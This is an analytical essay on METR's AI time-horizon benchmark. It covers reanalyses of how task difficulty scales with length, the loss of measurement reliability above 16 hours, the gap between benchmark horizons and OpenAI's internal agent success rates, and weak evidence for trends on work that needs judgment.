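METR's method assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time its length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human completion time with a flexible curve shared by all the models.

The curve was close to straight for most lengths but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. A 20-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a three-minute one. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

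A flexible curve can fit noise, so Nguyen and Fithian also tested its predictions. They split the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the curve to four and predicted results on the fifth, repeating this for each group. Their two versions of the method beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy.

The correction matters mostly for models of the GPT-4 era with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new methods nearly agree, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself. Their result is more worrying for extrapolation, because difficulty may not keep rising along the same straight line for tasks of 100 or 1,000 hours. If difficulty barely rises over some range of task lengths, horizons will jump even if models barely improve, and if it rises steeply, horizons will seem to plateau.

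They also estimated each model's ability directly from its pattern of successes, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's graph may therefore be a better record of general ability on METR's tasks than of how long a task a model can do.

The horizon lengths themselves are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that they could shift by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. That would move the date at which models reach any given horizon by about five months if horizons double every 4.3 months, or eight months if they double every seven. Doubling times barely changed in the reanalysis, so METR's data are better evidence of how fast horizons have grown than of how long they are.

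A reliable past growth rate does not determine future growth. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four plausible curves to METR's data. The curves fit the past data equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### Above 16 hours

By 8 May 2026, when METR set its 16-hour limit on reliable estimates, the best models had become too good for the test.

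Suppose METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more were all exactly eight hours long. With a β of 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would solve about 21 of them on average, and one with a 32-hour horizon about 25. Doubling the horizon would therefore add only about four solved tasks, a difference that could arise by chance. The task lengths are also uncertain, since most are estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that one group of METR's tasks, which consists of open-ended research problems, has an eight-hour budget. For its own estimates, the paper uses only 96 tasks, all with human timings.

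With so few hard tasks left, small choices in the analysis matter more. METR had said as much in March.

For several months, the graph could not show whether the trend was continuing. Analysts who extended it had to rely on older models. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which projects when horizons will reach a working month and a working year, follows METR's rule of omitting any model above 16 hours. This rule can bias the slope downward, because the only mid-2026 models in the fit are those with estimates below the limit, including any that the test happened to underrate. As of May, METR had also not published horizons for several notable models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

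According to Faisal, METR's November update found that the length of task that models can complete was still doubling about every 3.6 months, but most of the human completion times for its new, longer tasks are estimates. These timings are therefore less reliable than those used in the older measurements.

### Projected horizons and work inside the companies

While METR's measurements were stalled, forecasters could convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons. Naam reports a 33-fold gap at 80% success between such a projection and OpenAI's internal work. The gap is 41-fold for Google's internal work, and the ratios are 111 and 114 for the original *AI 2027* scenario.

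These ratios compare the same models on both sides. Naam also gives a ratio of 133 for OpenAI, but it compares the best model in the world on 1 September with OpenAI's internal results, so part of the ratio comes from differences between models.

The OpenAI figure comes from the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), an 18 November report on how its researchers use coding agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates for tasks that researchers handed over and agents finished without help. The last three rows of the table apply METR's formula to those rates, assuming every task in a group has the length at the logarithmic midpoint of the group's range (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

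| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes agrees with the adjusted estimate that Faisal attributes to Naam. (Naam's ratio of 133 implies about 12 minutes.) So Naam's number for OpenAI is a fair reading of the company's data. For Google, Naam estimated about nine minutes from the model card published with Gemini 4 Argon.

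However, the 80% horizon of 16 minutes is extrapolated from tasks of two to eight hours. Rounding in the published percentages alone could put it anywhere from about 12 to 21 minutes, while the 50% horizon would stay between 2.1 and 2.3 hours. The benchmark's 80% horizon has a similar weakness. METR describes it as "kind of an afterthought" and notes that doing better on hard tasks can lower it, because the formula can't fit the top and bottom of the success curve separately. Moss argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

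The gap is smaller at 50% success than at 80%. OpenAI's internal 50% horizon is about eight times its 80% horizon, while on METR's tasks the 50% horizon is four to six times the 80% horizon. That difference would reduce Naam's 33-fold gap to between 16-fold and 24-fold.

The choice of success rate affects measured growth even more. Naam writes that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the projections did. In the table, the 80% horizon rises by only about 30% in seven months, while the 50% horizon rises 2.6-fold. The 50% horizon therefore doubles about every five months, which is between METR's long-run pace and its pace since 2023. By that measure, the horizon for real work inside OpenAI has grown roughly as fast as the benchmark trend, but from a much lower level. Some of the gain may come from researchers learning which tasks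 to delegate, rather than from better models.

### How much of the gap is real?

One of Naam's three objections to the comparison is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be a poor basis for projecting horizons. This probably can't explain most of the gap, because if the horizon doubles every four or six index points instead of every five, the projection for a model 19 points above GPT-5 changes by less than a factor of two.

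Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam has little Anthropic data because the company has not published anything as detailed. But a factor of 33 is five doublings, or about 25 index points, and OpenAI's best model roughly tied Anthropic's on the index in November. So Anthropic would need an enormous lead in real work that doesn't appear on benchmarks, which is possible but unlikely.

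The objection about impossible tasks is much stronger. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, such as making a bad idea work. If a fifth of delegated tasks at every length are impossible, even a perfect model succeeds only 80% of the time. A model that also fails a few of the possible tasks drops below 80% even on very short ones, so its 80% horizon is close to zero. On that assumption, removing the impossible tasks from OpenAI's October figures would raise the 80% horizon from 16 to about 44 minutes and shrink the gap by a factor of 2.7. The true share of impossible tasks could be higher or lower.

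METR and OpenAI also measure different people's time. METR says its two-hour tasks are best understood as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. OpenAI's figures are based on how long tasks take its researchers, who already know the code. When METR tried tasks from its own codebase, its engineers were about ten times as fast as outside contractors. If that ratio applied at OpenAI, an eight-hour benchmark task would correspond to less than an hour of a researcher's work.

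Together, these two differences could account for most of the factor of 33. The gap still matters because employers pay for the time of people who know the job, so multiplying a benchmark horizon by an employee's hourly wage would greatly overestimate what the model can replace. But a gap with these causes would be a roughly constant factor, which would delay the trend in real work without slowing it.

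Success also varies widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). OpenAI said in its first *Research acceleration* post (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were failing about two-thirds of their four-to-eight-hour tasks. Both statements can be true if the multi-day tasks are well chosen.

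OpenAI's researchers find the agents valuable. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The trade was hypothetical, but headcount has a true zero and equal units, which makes it easier to interpret than index points.

### Work that nobody can mark automatically

Nearly all the evidence for exponential growth comes from tasks that a computer can grade, which excludes work such as choosing a research direction. Tasks that a computer can grade are also the ones on which developers can most easily use reinforcement learning.

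METR has found similar exponential trends in several fields outside software, although the horizons themselves differed greatly. This supports the idea that growth rates carry over better than levels do. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that the time a task takes humans predicted AI success poorly on video tasks and on a broad range of economically relevant work. A time horizon means little there, because longer tasks aren't reliably harder for AI. METR also found that models performed substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

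The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included several judgment tasks. In one, models designed evaluations that METR's staff could not use. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. Some OpenAI researchers interviewed for the company's November report also complained about agents' research judgment, though they credited OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with helping to find key ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra.

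Models are also improving at work that requires judgment. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas the best models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, however. METR has only a few judgment tasks, and its researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

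A steady benchmark trend therefore supports stronger forecasts for some kinds of work than for others. On well-specified tasks like METR's, it is reasonable to expect horizons to become about three to ten times as long over the next year, based on doubling times of seven months and 3.6 months. A company forecasting gains in its own work should start from its own success rates. OpenAI's results suggest that these rates can improve at a similar pace, but seven months of data from one company isn't enough to establish that. For work that depends on judgment, the evidence supports expecting improvement over the next year, but not at any particular rate.
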